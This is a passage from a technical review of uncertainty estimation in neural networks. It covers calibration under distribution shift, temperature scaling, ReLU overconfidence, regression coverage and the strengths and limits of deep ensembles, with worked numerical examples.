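| Hauberg | 2026 | Why neural networks lost their uncertainty | Tests on unfamiliar images | None recommended | Code for the school's challenge |
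| Gavves | 2019 | A distribution for each weight | Almost none | Dropout, Bayes by Backprop | Gal's dropout demo |
| Bursuc | 2020 or later | Real-world failures | Taken from the NeurIPS slides | Dropout during prediction | PyTorch |
| Steinbach and colleagues | 2024, 2025 | What uncertainty is | Not on the agenda | Dropout, deep ensembles | PyTorch |
| Shelmanov and colleagues | 2025, 2026 | Hallucinations | Not on the programme | Scores for filtering answers | LM-Polygraph |

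### What a student can still use

The slides have lasted better than the code. The slides by Tran and colleagues, Wilson, and Hauberg are online, as is a recording of the NeurIPS tutorial. Local AI groups in Freiburg and Heidelberg presented that tutorial online with an introduction and a discussion led by an expert, and the event is still listed on Meetup. Their format is worth copying because the slides alone are terse. Gal's resource page at the University of Oxford has his slides, the demonstrations and a practical by Ivan Nazarov.

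The experiments are harder to rerun. Ovadia and colleagues no longer maintain the code for their 2019 benchmark and direct users to the Uncertainty Baselines library, which grew to 19 methods on 9 tasks. In *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021), Google hoped that other researchers would not have to repeat its careful tuning. At that point, Google had released full results only for the diabetic eye disease task.

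Uncertainty Baselines is less active than it was, though not abandoned. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, recorded 122 open issues in spring 2025. OpenTrain AI's *Uncertainty Baselines* page rates the work's reproducibility as moderate and dates the latest change to 2 February 2026. A recent change may be tiny, so the date is weak evidence that the old experiments still run. Tran and Nado kept each experiment in its own script so that a newcomer could copy and understand it, and accepted that this would make upgrading the whole library more work. The library also mixes three programming frameworks.

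TorchUncertainty is the safer choice for learning the subject in 2026. Its documentation has short worked tutorials on temperature scaling, ensembles, Bayesian networks and OOD detection, and one on evaluating a model under distribution shift, which would fill the gap in the Helmholtz agendas. Uncertainty Baselines is still where to find the exact settings behind the Google results. A student could learn about the problem from the NeurIPS slides, then work through the TorchUncertainty tutorials. Cambridge University Press is also due to publish a textbook on the geometry behind Hauberg's lectures.

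## Does calibration get worse when the data change?

Calibration usually gets worse when the data change. Tran and colleagues open their NeurIPS tutorial by asking whether networks become less confident as they become less accurate on increasingly damaged ImageNet-C photographs. Their plots show that the quality of the uncertainty estimates falls along with accuracy, and that the networks make "overconfident mistakes".

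Calibration error would stay the same on corrupted images if confidence fell as much as accuracy. *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (2021) reports results for a 50-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. On clean test images, its accuracy was 95.3% and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03. On corrupted images, its accuracy was 76.3% and its ECE was 0.17. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, average confidence fell from about 98% to about 93%, which is about a quarter of the 19-point fall in accuracy. The tutorial's slide title, "Neural networks do not know when they don't know", is therefore slightly too strong, since confidence did fall on the corrupted images.

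### The corrupted photographs

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C from the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection with a thousand classes. They used programs to add 15 kinds of damage (forms of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion), each at five strengths. Most imitate problems that real cameras have, such as Gaussian noise in poor light, motion blur when the camera moves quickly, and frost on the lens. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. Researchers can use either set to increase the shift one step at a time.

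Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because the benchmark is meant to test networks on types of damage that were not in their training data. Earlier researchers had found that training a network on one type of blur did not prepare it for others. Hendrycks and Dietterich also compared a newer, 50-layer network with AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. The newer network made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean photographs but 77% as many, on average, on damaged ones, so progress on the standard test had carried over only partly.

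### The 2019 experiment behind the slides

The tutorial's plots come from Ovadia and colleagues, who included two of the three lecturers, Lakshminarayanan and Snoek. Lakshminarayanan was partly testing his own method, deep ensembles, but the group published its code and the models' predictions so others could check the results.

For CIFAR-10 they trained a 20-layer ResNet, a common type of image network, and for ImageNet a 50-layer one. They then tested both on 16 of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption types at five intensities, which gives 80 damaged versions of each test set. They compared seven ways of getting a probability:

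- the confidence of an ordinary network
- the same confidence after temperature scaling
- dropout during prediction, averaged over 128 runs
- a deep ensemble of ten networks
- variational inference, which learns a distribution over the weights
- dropout in the last layer only
- variational inference in the last layer only

Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the corruption became more intense. Ovadia and colleagues chart each intensity separately and summarise the ECE over all the corrupted versions in tables. In the figures below, the median is the ECE of a typical corrupted version, and a quarter of the versions had an ECE above the upper quartile.

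| Method | CIFAR-10, median ECE | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median ECE | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | not reported | not reported |
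| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, confidence and accuracy typically differed by about 13 percentage points, and by at least 29 points on the worst quarter of the corrupted sets.

Which method is better calibrated depends on how badly the images are corrupted. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.022 at the lower quartile, which presumably reflects mild corruptions, and the ensemble had 0.031. At the upper quartile, temperature scaling had 0.180 and the ensemble 0.110. Comparing the two only on mildly corrupted images would therefore lead to choosing the worse method for badly corrupted ones. Good calibration on clean data didn't usually predict good calibration under shift either.

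Ensembles did best overall, and Ovadia and colleagues ruled out the simplest explanation, that ten networks have more parameters than one. Doubling the number of filters in an ordinary network did not improve its accuracy or calibration at medium and high shift intensities.

The results for dropout are more mixed than the paper's summary, which ranks it consistently above temperature scaling. On ImageNet, dropout had a lower ECE than temperature scaling but a worse median Brier score, 0.754 against 0.726. The ordinary network scored 0.733, so by this measure dropout made the predictions slightly worse.

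Ovadia and colleagues also tested text and advertising data. They trained text networks on ten of the twenty topics in a collection of newsgroup posts, then gave them posts from the other ten. Only the ensemble's predictions had consistently higher entropy on the new topics, and temperature scaling made little difference.

The advertising task was to predict clicks, using 37 million records. To imitate categories that come and go over time, the researchers replaced more and more of the category values with random ones. Temperature scaling made calibration worse on this task, with a median ECE of 0.113 against 0.097 for the ordinary network, and its Brier score was worse too. The ensemble had the best Brier score at most levels of shift, but its median ECE of 0.100 was no better than the ordinary network's.

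These figures describe networks from 2019. Newer image models learn from far more data, so they need separate tests.

### An exception that did not last

Ovadia and colleagues found an exception to the general pattern when they rotated handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset or slid them sideways. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the unaltered test digits, but under strong shift it had the best Brier score by a wide margin, because it was less confident in general and made far fewer confident mistakes. Most of the other methods also gave high confidence to images from Not-MNIST, a set of letters, for which no digit is the right answer.

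The evidence for a Bayesian approach is weaker on the larger tasks. On CIFAR-10 the researchers had to alter the network considerably to train it this way. They put distributions on only some of the weights, removed a standard normalisation step and carefully tuned the starting values. The median ECE was half that of an ordinary network. Temperature scaling had a lower median ECE but a worse Brier score. For ImageNet they reported only the last-layer version, which was slightly worse calibrated than the ordinary network at the median.

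The method failed on the advertising data. Its ECE was 0.254 at every quartile, so the amount of shift made no difference. About a quarter of the records were clicks, so a model that predicted "no click" with near certainty for every advertisement would get roughly the same score. Ovadia and colleagues warn that the ranking on MNIST did not carry over to their other datasets. A method that does best on handwritten digits should be tested on a larger dataset before anyone relies on it.

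### What temperature scaling can and can't correct

Temperature scaling is the cheapest repair in the courses. It divides every raw score by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

T is chosen after the network has been trained and its weights frozen. The network is run on a validation set (labelled examples held back from training) to find the T that gives the lowest log loss. This search takes a fraction of a second because T is a single number. Every later prediction uses the same T, which doesn't change the network's answers or, therefore, its accuracy.

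With two classes, the confidence depends only on the difference between the scores and the temperature. If the scores differ by 3, the confidence at temperature 1 is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 0.95. At temperature 2, the difference shrinks to 1.5 and the confidence falls to 0.82. Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3% by fitting only the temperature.

Temperature scaling assumes that the validation and test data come from the same distribution. If they don't, the fitted temperature can leave the network overconfident. For example, suppose a two-class network's scores always differ by 3 on clean images and it is right 82% of the time. The fitted temperature is 2, which makes its confidence 82% as well. On blurred images the difference falls to 2.4, so the same temperature gives 77% confidence, but accuracy falls to 60%.

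| Images | Accuracy | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 | Confidence at T = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Blurred | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The fitted temperature removes all of the calibration error on clean images. On blurred images it reduces the gap between confidence and accuracy from 32 points to 17, which still leaves the network badly overconfident. The blurred images need a temperature of about 6, which would make the network 20 points underconfident on clean ones. The clean validation set contains no information about accuracy on blurred images, so fitting to it could not have found the right temperature for them. This is why Tran and colleagues warn about the method.

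Adding corrupted images to the validation set only partly solves the problem. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, fitted one temperature to all of ImageNet-C. Calibration looked good on the pooled images because overconfidence on some corruptions cancelled underconfidence on others, but it was much worse on individual corruptions. They then fitted a separate temperature for each corruption and trained a linear model to predict the temperature from the network's internal features. On corruptions left out of the fitting, a 50-layer network had an average ECE of 6.9% with no correction, 5.7% with a single temperature and 4.6% with a predicted one.

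*Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) also sets a temperature for each input. As motion blur increased on CIFAR-10-C, its calibration error stayed below that of a single temperature, but the error rose for every method. Yu and colleagues' version has a further drawback because it needs labelled examples of several kinds of shift in advance, which a clinic about to buy its first new scanner does not have.

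### Why confidence stays high

With the temperature fixed, calibration under shift depends on the network's scores shrinking when its accuracy falls. *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* gives one reason they shrink too little. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and its last layer compares this vector with a weight vector for each class. The score for a class is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The angle reflects how well the image matches the class. The length of the feature vector multiplies every class's score, so doubling it has the same effect as halving the temperature.

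When the researchers added noise to CIFAR-100 images, the angles changed but the lengths stayed close to those for clean images. During training, the calibration error on noisy images rose along with the average length. This correlation could have other causes, but the explanation became more convincing when they changed the network to make the length respond to unfamiliar inputs. The expected calibration error (ECE) on corrupted CIFAR-10 images then fell from 0.17 to 0.06, with almost the same accuracy.

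*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a theorem about inputs much further from the training data. It studies networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input.

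Now take almost any input and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it moves outwards in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and come back to it later, and there are only finitely many of them. Eventually the line enters a region that it never leaves. From then on each class score changes at a constant rate. If class k has the highest rate, its confidence is

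$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{-(r_k - r_l)\alpha + (b_l - b_k)}},$$

where $r_l$ is the rate for class l and $b_l$ a constant. Every term in the sum shrinks to zero as α grows, so the confidence tends to 1. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical slopes in the region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition.

Temperature scaling only delays this rise in confidence. If the two scores in a two-class network start equal and one gains 0.5 on the other for each unit of α, confidence reaches 0.993 at α = 10. With a temperature of 2, it reaches that value at α = 20. The rise explains a figure in the NeurIPS tutorial, in which an ordinary network is highly confident in areas far from any training point. Next to it, Tran and colleagues show the ideal, where confidence is high only near the data.

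The theorem does not directly cover photographs, since pixel values have a minimum and a maximum and an image can't move outwards for ever. Hein and colleagues therefore tested image classifiers directly. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.83 on smoothed random noise. Even 0.80 is far too high, because the network can only answer with an animal or a vehicle, so every prediction on a house number is wrong. When the researchers searched near each noise image for the version with the highest confidence, the average rose to 1.00, though the pictures still looked like noise.

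Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, which do not become highly confident far from the training data. These networks' scores are sums of terms that shrink towards zero with distance from the training examples, so far from the data each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. High confidence far from the data therefore results from how ReLU networks extend their scores beyond the training examples, and a different design can prevent it.

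### Artificial damage and real shifts

Corrupted images are convenient for comparing methods, but they cover only a narrow range of possible shifts. The correct labels and the class proportions stay the same, no new classes appear, and each image usually has only one kind of damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the real world, but their summary score counts all 15 corruptions equally. The appropriate weights depend on the application, since snow matters a great deal for a self-driving car but is irrelevant to an eye clinic. Tran and colleagues recommend also testing on a large collection of real shifts, including objects in unusual poses, artistic renditions and neighbouring frames of a video.

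Calibration error can be much larger on real shifts than on ImageNet-C. Yu and colleagues found that an uncorrected 50-layer network had an ECE of 7% on ImageNet-C, 11% on photographs of landmarks from different contributors, and 26% on microscope images of cells from different experiments. The tasks differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that real shifts are harder, but it does show that a small error on ImageNet-C doesn't guarantee a small error on other data.

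The ranking of methods seems to carry over from corrupted images to other kinds of shift better than the size of the error does. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on data that also included sequences from sixty other classes. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with confidence of 0.9 or more were correct, since every prediction on an unknown class counted as an error. Tests on corrupted images are reasonable for choosing between methods for image classifiers, but they give a poor estimate of how wrong a deployed system will be.

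### Predicting quantities

In regression, uncertainty often takes the form of an interval. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, and its coverage is how often it does. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (Lakara, Seth and colleagues, 2021) compared predicted and actual errors in temperature forecasts by decision-tree models. The average gap between the two was 3.6 times the predicted error for a single model and 1.1 times for an ensemble of ten, so even the ensemble's errors were roughly twice as large as predicted.

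In October 2026, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis published a much broader test, *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. They point out that earlier studies of shift had mostly used classifiers and synthetic corruptions. They tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, shifting each dataset along a physical variable such as the age of concrete or the speed of a ship. There were three levels of testing. At the first level, the test cases came from the same conditions as the training data. Under soft shift, they were concentrated at one end of the range but still overlapped with the training data. Under hard shift, they came from conditions with little or no training data, such as concrete older than any in the training set. The table gives average coverage for six of the methods.

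| Method | Same conditions | Soft shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Variational inference | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Conformal prediction, fixed width | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Conformal prediction with a Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

Under soft shift, coverage seemed tolerable on average but was weaker in some subgroups, falling to 0.81 for the ensemble in its worst one. Under hard shift, no method that always gave an interval had average coverage close to 0.95, and tuning a method on the training conditions gave almost no indication of how it would perform.

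Lawal and colleagues found that no method was consistently best under hard shift, so the ensemble's success in 2019 was not repeated. With only seven datasets, however, their test could easily miss a real difference. Outside the range of the training data, each ReLU network extrapolates linearly, and the members of an ensemble may or may not extrapolate in different directions. The ensemble's intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger, but not by enough to account for them.

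Methods based on decision trees failed differently, because they predict a constant beyond their training range. When trained on buildings with windows up to a certain size, they predicted the same heating load, about 22.8 kWh per square metre, for buildings with larger windows, where the true average was 25.4. Their intervals contained the true value at most 4% of the time. Gaussian processes widen their intervals away from the data, which raises coverage. But on a ship-engine dataset, one version reached full coverage with intervals twice as wide as the entire range of values, which is too wide to be useful to an engineer.

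One method, a form of conformal prediction, gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones and can return no answer. On the five datasets that required extrapolation, it returned no answer 98% of the time, which Lawal and colleagues consider the right response. But on old concrete it gave intervals for 3% of cases, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true strength.

The experiments were limited in that the neural networks were small, with at most 3,000 training rows, and four of the datasets came from simulators or towing tanks. But another came from a low-cost air-quality sensor deployed in an Italian city, which the researchers calibrated on data from before December 2004 and tested on the winter that followed. The Gaussian process's coverage was between 0.69 and 0.74 in every month from December to March, compared with at least 0.93 on held-out readings from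 the earlier period. The change was hard to see in the sensor readings, because for any one input at most 1.6% of the winter values lay outside the earlier range. The relation between those readings and the true level of carbon monoxide had changed. A check on the inputs alone can't detect that, so an operator would have to compare some predictions with a reference instrument during the winter.

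## Why does averaging several networks help?

Networks trained from different random starts make partly different mistakes, so their average prediction is usually more accurate than a typical member's. It is also less confident where the members disagree. People entering machine learning competitions had long averaged networks to gain accuracy. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) tested whether averaging also gives good estimates of uncertainty. The method it proposed, the deep ensemble, became the standard baseline for other methods.

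### The method

For classification there are four steps:

1. Choose the number of networks, M. The recommended default is five.
2. Give each network its own random starting weights.
3. Train each one separately on the whole training set, in its own random order, using a proper scoring rule such as log loss.
4. Run a new input through every network and average the predicted probabilities.

The original version optionally included adversarial training, which adds copies of the training examples altered slightly to raise the loss. This helped on handwritten digits, but on house numbers the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. Tran and colleagues leave it out and rerun ordinary training with different random seeds.

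Suppose three members of an ensemble give the class "cat" probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.30. The average is 0.73, so the third network makes the ensemble much less confident than the first two. If all three members give 0.95, the average stays at 0.95, whether or not they are right. An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members share, for instance if each has learned to recognise cows by the grass around them. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed letters to networks trained on digits, the members agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1.

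Older ensembles often used bagging, which trains each member on a random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse. A resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and the networks already differ because they start from different random weights.

For regression, each network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and training minimises

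$$\frac{\ln \sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

which is the log loss for a bell curve, apart from a constant. A small variance makes errors expensive, while a large one raises the loss even when the prediction is accurate. The ensemble's mean μ* is the average of the members' means, and its variance is

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2.$$

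The average of the members' variances represents data uncertainty, and the spread of their means represents model uncertainty. For example, if three networks forecast temperatures of 10, 12 and 17 degrees, each with a variance of 4, the ensemble's mean is 13 and its variance is 4 + 8.7 = 12.7. The standard deviation is therefore 3.6 degrees, compared with 2 for each member.

Better uncertainty estimates did not always come with better predictions. On a dataset of building energy use, the ensemble had a lower (better) log loss than dropout, 1.38 against 1.99, but a larger typical error, 2.09 against 1.66. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues think this is because they trained the networks to predict good probabilities rather than to minimize squared error.

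### Why the average scores better

If the photograph in the example is a cat, the three members' log losses are 0.01, 0.11 and 1.20, which average 0.44. The ensemble's log loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. The ensemble can never do worse than the members' average on this measure, because

$$-\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right) \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(-\ln p_m\right),$$

where $p_m$ is the probability that member m gives to the correct class. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which applies to any curve that bends upwards, as −ln p does. A straight line between two points on such a curve lies above it, so averaging the losses gives at least as much as taking the loss of the average. The two sides are equal only if all the members give the correct class the same probability.

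*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) explains that the same holds for the Brier score, where the improvement exactly equals the variance of the members' probabilities. In the cat example, the members' squared errors average 0.167 and the ensemble's is 0.073. The difference, 0.094, is the variance of the members' probabilities, 0.99, 0.90 and 0.30.

Because the inequality holds for every input, it also holds on any dataset, however far the data have shifted. But it compares the ensemble with its average member, not its best, and the member that gave 0.99 did better than the ensemble on this photograph. In practice, though, ensembles tend to generalise better than any of their members, according to *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a paper on forecasting El Niño.

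The inequality doesn't apply to accuracy. Suppose there are two classes, and three members assign probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10 to the correct class. Two of the three are right, but the average is 0.37, so the ensemble is wrong.

The gains shrink quickly as members are added. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured them on ImageNet:

| Members | Error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
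| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

Five members gave almost nine-tenths of the improvement that ten gave, because the part of the Brier score that comes from random differences between members is inversely proportional to the number of members. Two members remove half of this part, five remove 80% and ten remove 90%. Ovadia and colleagues also found in their 2019 benchmark that five members gave most of the gain under shift.

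### Why different starts give different networks

Averaging several networks helps only if they differ, so the method depends on random starting weights producing different networks. Training moves the weights downhill on the loss, which has many separate valleys, and the starting weights largely determine which valley a network ends up in.

Networks with different weights can make the same predictions, so Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared both in *Deep Ensembles*. They trained image networks several times from different starting weights and saved snapshots during each run. Snapshots from the same run mostly gave the same predictions. The finished networks from separate runs had similar accuracy, but their predictions for individual images differed much more often.

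They also tried to get variety more cheaply by changing the weights of one trained network, for instance with dropout or random noise. The altered networks stayed close to the original in their predictions, and pushing them further away cost accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, which none of the networks had trained on, a measure of disagreement was 0.384 for separately started networks, 0.153 for snapshots of one run, and 0.034 for networks drawn from a simple bell curve around one run's weights. Fort and colleagues argue that this is why ensembles had beaten methods that explore only one valley. (Whether an ensemble counts as a Bayesian method is a separate dispute.)

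Separately trained networks still share many mistakes. If two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes made unrelated errors, they would disagree on about 19% of images. The real networks disagreed less than they would have if their errors were unrelated, so a better ensemble is possible in principle.

A random seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Fort and colleagues varied them separately and found that both add variety among the networks, but the starting weights add more. When both were fixed, repeated runs on Google's TPU chips produced identical networks, while runs on graphics processors still differed slightly. Members of an ensemble of pretrained models usually start from the same weights, so they lose the larger source of variety.

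### Cheaper versions

An ensemble of five networks takes five times the training, memory and computation of a single network. This is practical for a small classifier but not always for a large one. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), a study of medical scans, used only three members because each took about 29 hours to train. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) calls it unrealistic to keep more than a few copies of a multi-billion-parameter model in memory.

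**BatchEnsemble.** Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, let all the members share one large set of weights, W, and give each member two short lists of multipliers. Member i uses the weights

$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^\top),$$

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The list $r_i$ has one number for each input to the layer and $s_i$ has one for each output. If a shared weight is 0.5 and its two multipliers are 1.2 and 0.9, the member's weight is 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.9 = 0.54. In practice there is no need to construct $W_i$. It is enough to multiply the layer's inputs by $r_i$, apply the shared weights, and multiply the results by $s_i$.

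A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so four separate networks need 4 million for that layer. BatchEnsemble shares one million weights among the four members and adds 2,000 multipliers for each, for a total of 1.008 million. For a whole 32-layer image network, Wen and colleagues report that four members add 10% more parameters, compared with 300% for a deep ensemble. Each input still goes through the network once per member, but the hardware can process the copies together. Wen and colleagues measured a threefold speed-up at test time over an ordinary ensemble of four.

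Tran and colleagues told their 2020 audience that BatchEnsemble was consistently the best method for a given number of parameters. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result for 18-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on the most heavily corrupted images. The last column gives the entropy-based measure of disagreement, which is zero if all the members agree.

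| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.558 | 0.323 | none |
| Dropout | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.575 | 0.206 | 0.176 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.547 | 0.308 | 0.008 |

BatchEnsemble performed almost like a single network because its members barely disagreed. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, the members had nearly identical weights and gave nearly identical answers. Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that the weight settings BatchEnsemble can reach are a vanishingly small part of those separate networks can reach. The low measured disagreement supports their explanation, but the proof alone would be weak evidence because even a small set of weight settings can contain very different functions.

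Zamyatin and colleagues trained their networks for 75 passes through the data, while Wen and colleagues used larger networks and 250 to 375 passes. The original gains may depend on that extra size and training. The 2026 result is probably the better guide for someone with an ordinary budget. Measuring how often the members disagree is a quick check before relying on any method of this kind. The deep ensemble was the best calibrated in this test, but its ECE of 0.206 is still very high.

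In **MIMO** (multi-input, multi-output), Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues fit several ensemble members inside one network (*Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, 2020). They were encouraged by earlier findings that one can delete 70–80% of a network's connections without losing accuracy, which suggests room for three or four smaller networks.

With three members, each training step joins three randomly chosen images into one input, and the network has three outputs, one to classify each image. A picture of a ship doesn't help classify a picture of a dog, so each output learns to ignore the other two images. To classify a new photograph, one feeds the network three copies of it and averages the outputs. The extra inputs and outputs added about 0.03% to the parameters of the 28-layer network tested, and prediction took almost the same time as before.

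MIMO's members need separate inputs to make diverse predictions. When Havasi and colleagues gave a network several outputs but only one input image, the outputs relied on the same features and made nearly identical predictions. With separate inputs, MIMO's members were about as diverse as separately trained networks. But the members share one network's capacity, so each gets worse as more are added. On ImageNet, a harder task, the network didn't have enough capacity for fully independent members, so the researchers sometimes gave them the same image during training to let them share features.

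**Hyperparameter ensembles.** Hyperparameters are settings a person chooses before training, such as the learning rate. Tran and colleagues teach a method from Wenzel and colleagues, which is to train many networks with randomly chosen hyperparameters and seeds, then build the ensemble one network at a time, always adding the one that most improves the average prediction.

The best addition may be a network that is weak on its own. Suppose three networks give the correct label these probabilities on two validation images:

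| Network or pair | First image | Second image | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| A and B averaged | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| A and C averaged | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.47 |

B on its own is better than C, but it fails on the same image as A, so the greedy method chooses C. This approach does not reduce the training required, and it mainly suits a team that would search over settings anyway and can reuse the networks it would otherwise discard. Tran and colleagues report that it gives better accuracy and uncertainty estimates than changing only the seed.

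### Would one larger network do as well?

Abe and colleagues accept that ensembles outperform their members but doubt that they offer anything a better single network wouldn't. They compared an ensemble of four 18-layer networks with one wider network that performed equally well. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer, harder test set. Both also improved on a single small network for mostly the same images, and their per-image improvements were correlated at 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer set.

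Abe and colleagues then tested whether ensembles are more robust to shift than single networks of the same accuracy. Across many single networks, accuracy on the original test set predicts accuracy on a shifted one well, so an ensemble with extra robustness would be more accurate on the shifted data than this relation predicts. The ensembles did better on shifted data, but none clearly exceeded the prediction, even those that combined different network designs. Abe and colleagues also found no extra robustness when they tested dropout, BatchEnsemble and MIMO.

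Their finding on disagreement is more worrying for anyone who uses it to detect unfamiliar images. Ensemble members disagree more on such images, but Abe and colleagues found almost the same amount of disagreement when they compared familiar and unfamiliar images that left individual members equally unsure. Disagreement therefore rose along with the members' own uncertainty, with little sign that it separately indicates unfamiliarity.

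This is compatible with Ovadia and colleagues' 2019 finding that a network with twice the filters did not match an ensemble. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the weights in most layers, while their ensemble had ten times the weights of one network, so a different enlargement might still have succeeded. Abe and colleagues chose a single network that matched the ensemble's performance, whatever its size.

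*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect an ensemble to match a single larger model. It studies random-feature models, which are simplified networks whose early layers stay at their random starting values while only the last layer is trained. If each model has more features than there are training examples, an infinite ensemble makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. With a finite budget, an ensemble of M models with D features each should perform about as well as one model with M × D features. The expected gain over that larger model is therefore small, but the theory is consistent with a large gain over the individual members.

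In the same setting, the variance among the members' predictions measures how much a prediction would change if the model were made much larger. This variance generally differs from the uncertainty due to a lack of data, although the two agree if the random features follow a bell curve. Dern and colleagues therefore advise caution when using ensembles in safety-critical applications.

When only the last layer is trained, the loss has no separate valleys, so the theorem can't represent the effect that Fort and colleagues observed. It also covers only regression, and the supporting experiments with fully trained networks used small networks to predict house prices. Still, the theorem agrees with what Abe and colleagues found in trained image classifiers, and together the two results make a good case against treating an ensemble as a special source of robustness.

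There are still practical reasons to use ensembles. Even Abe and colleagues call them a reliable way to improve a network, and concede that training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward. Making a network larger can also harm its calibration. A team with a working network can train four more on separate machines without redesigning anything. The 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still treats deep ensembles as the gold standard, with cautions.

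### When averaging makes calibration worse

Averaging the networks' predictions generally lowers confidence, which helps only if the members are overconfident. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2020) shows that averaging well-calibrated members can produce a poorly calibrated ensemble.

Suppose three networks choose between two classes. Each always has a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, so each is calibrated, and their errors are independent. All three agree 52% of the time, and the ensemble's confidence is then 0.8. Otherwise two outvote one, and the ensemble's confidence is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.6. Its average confidence is 0.70, but it is right 90% of the time. The ensemble is about 20 points underconfident because averaging raised accuracy and lowered confidence.

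The same thing happened with real networks on CIFAR-100:

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Average of such networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.78 |
| One network after temperature scaling | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Average of temperature-scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.86 |
| Average first, then temperature scaling | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.77 |

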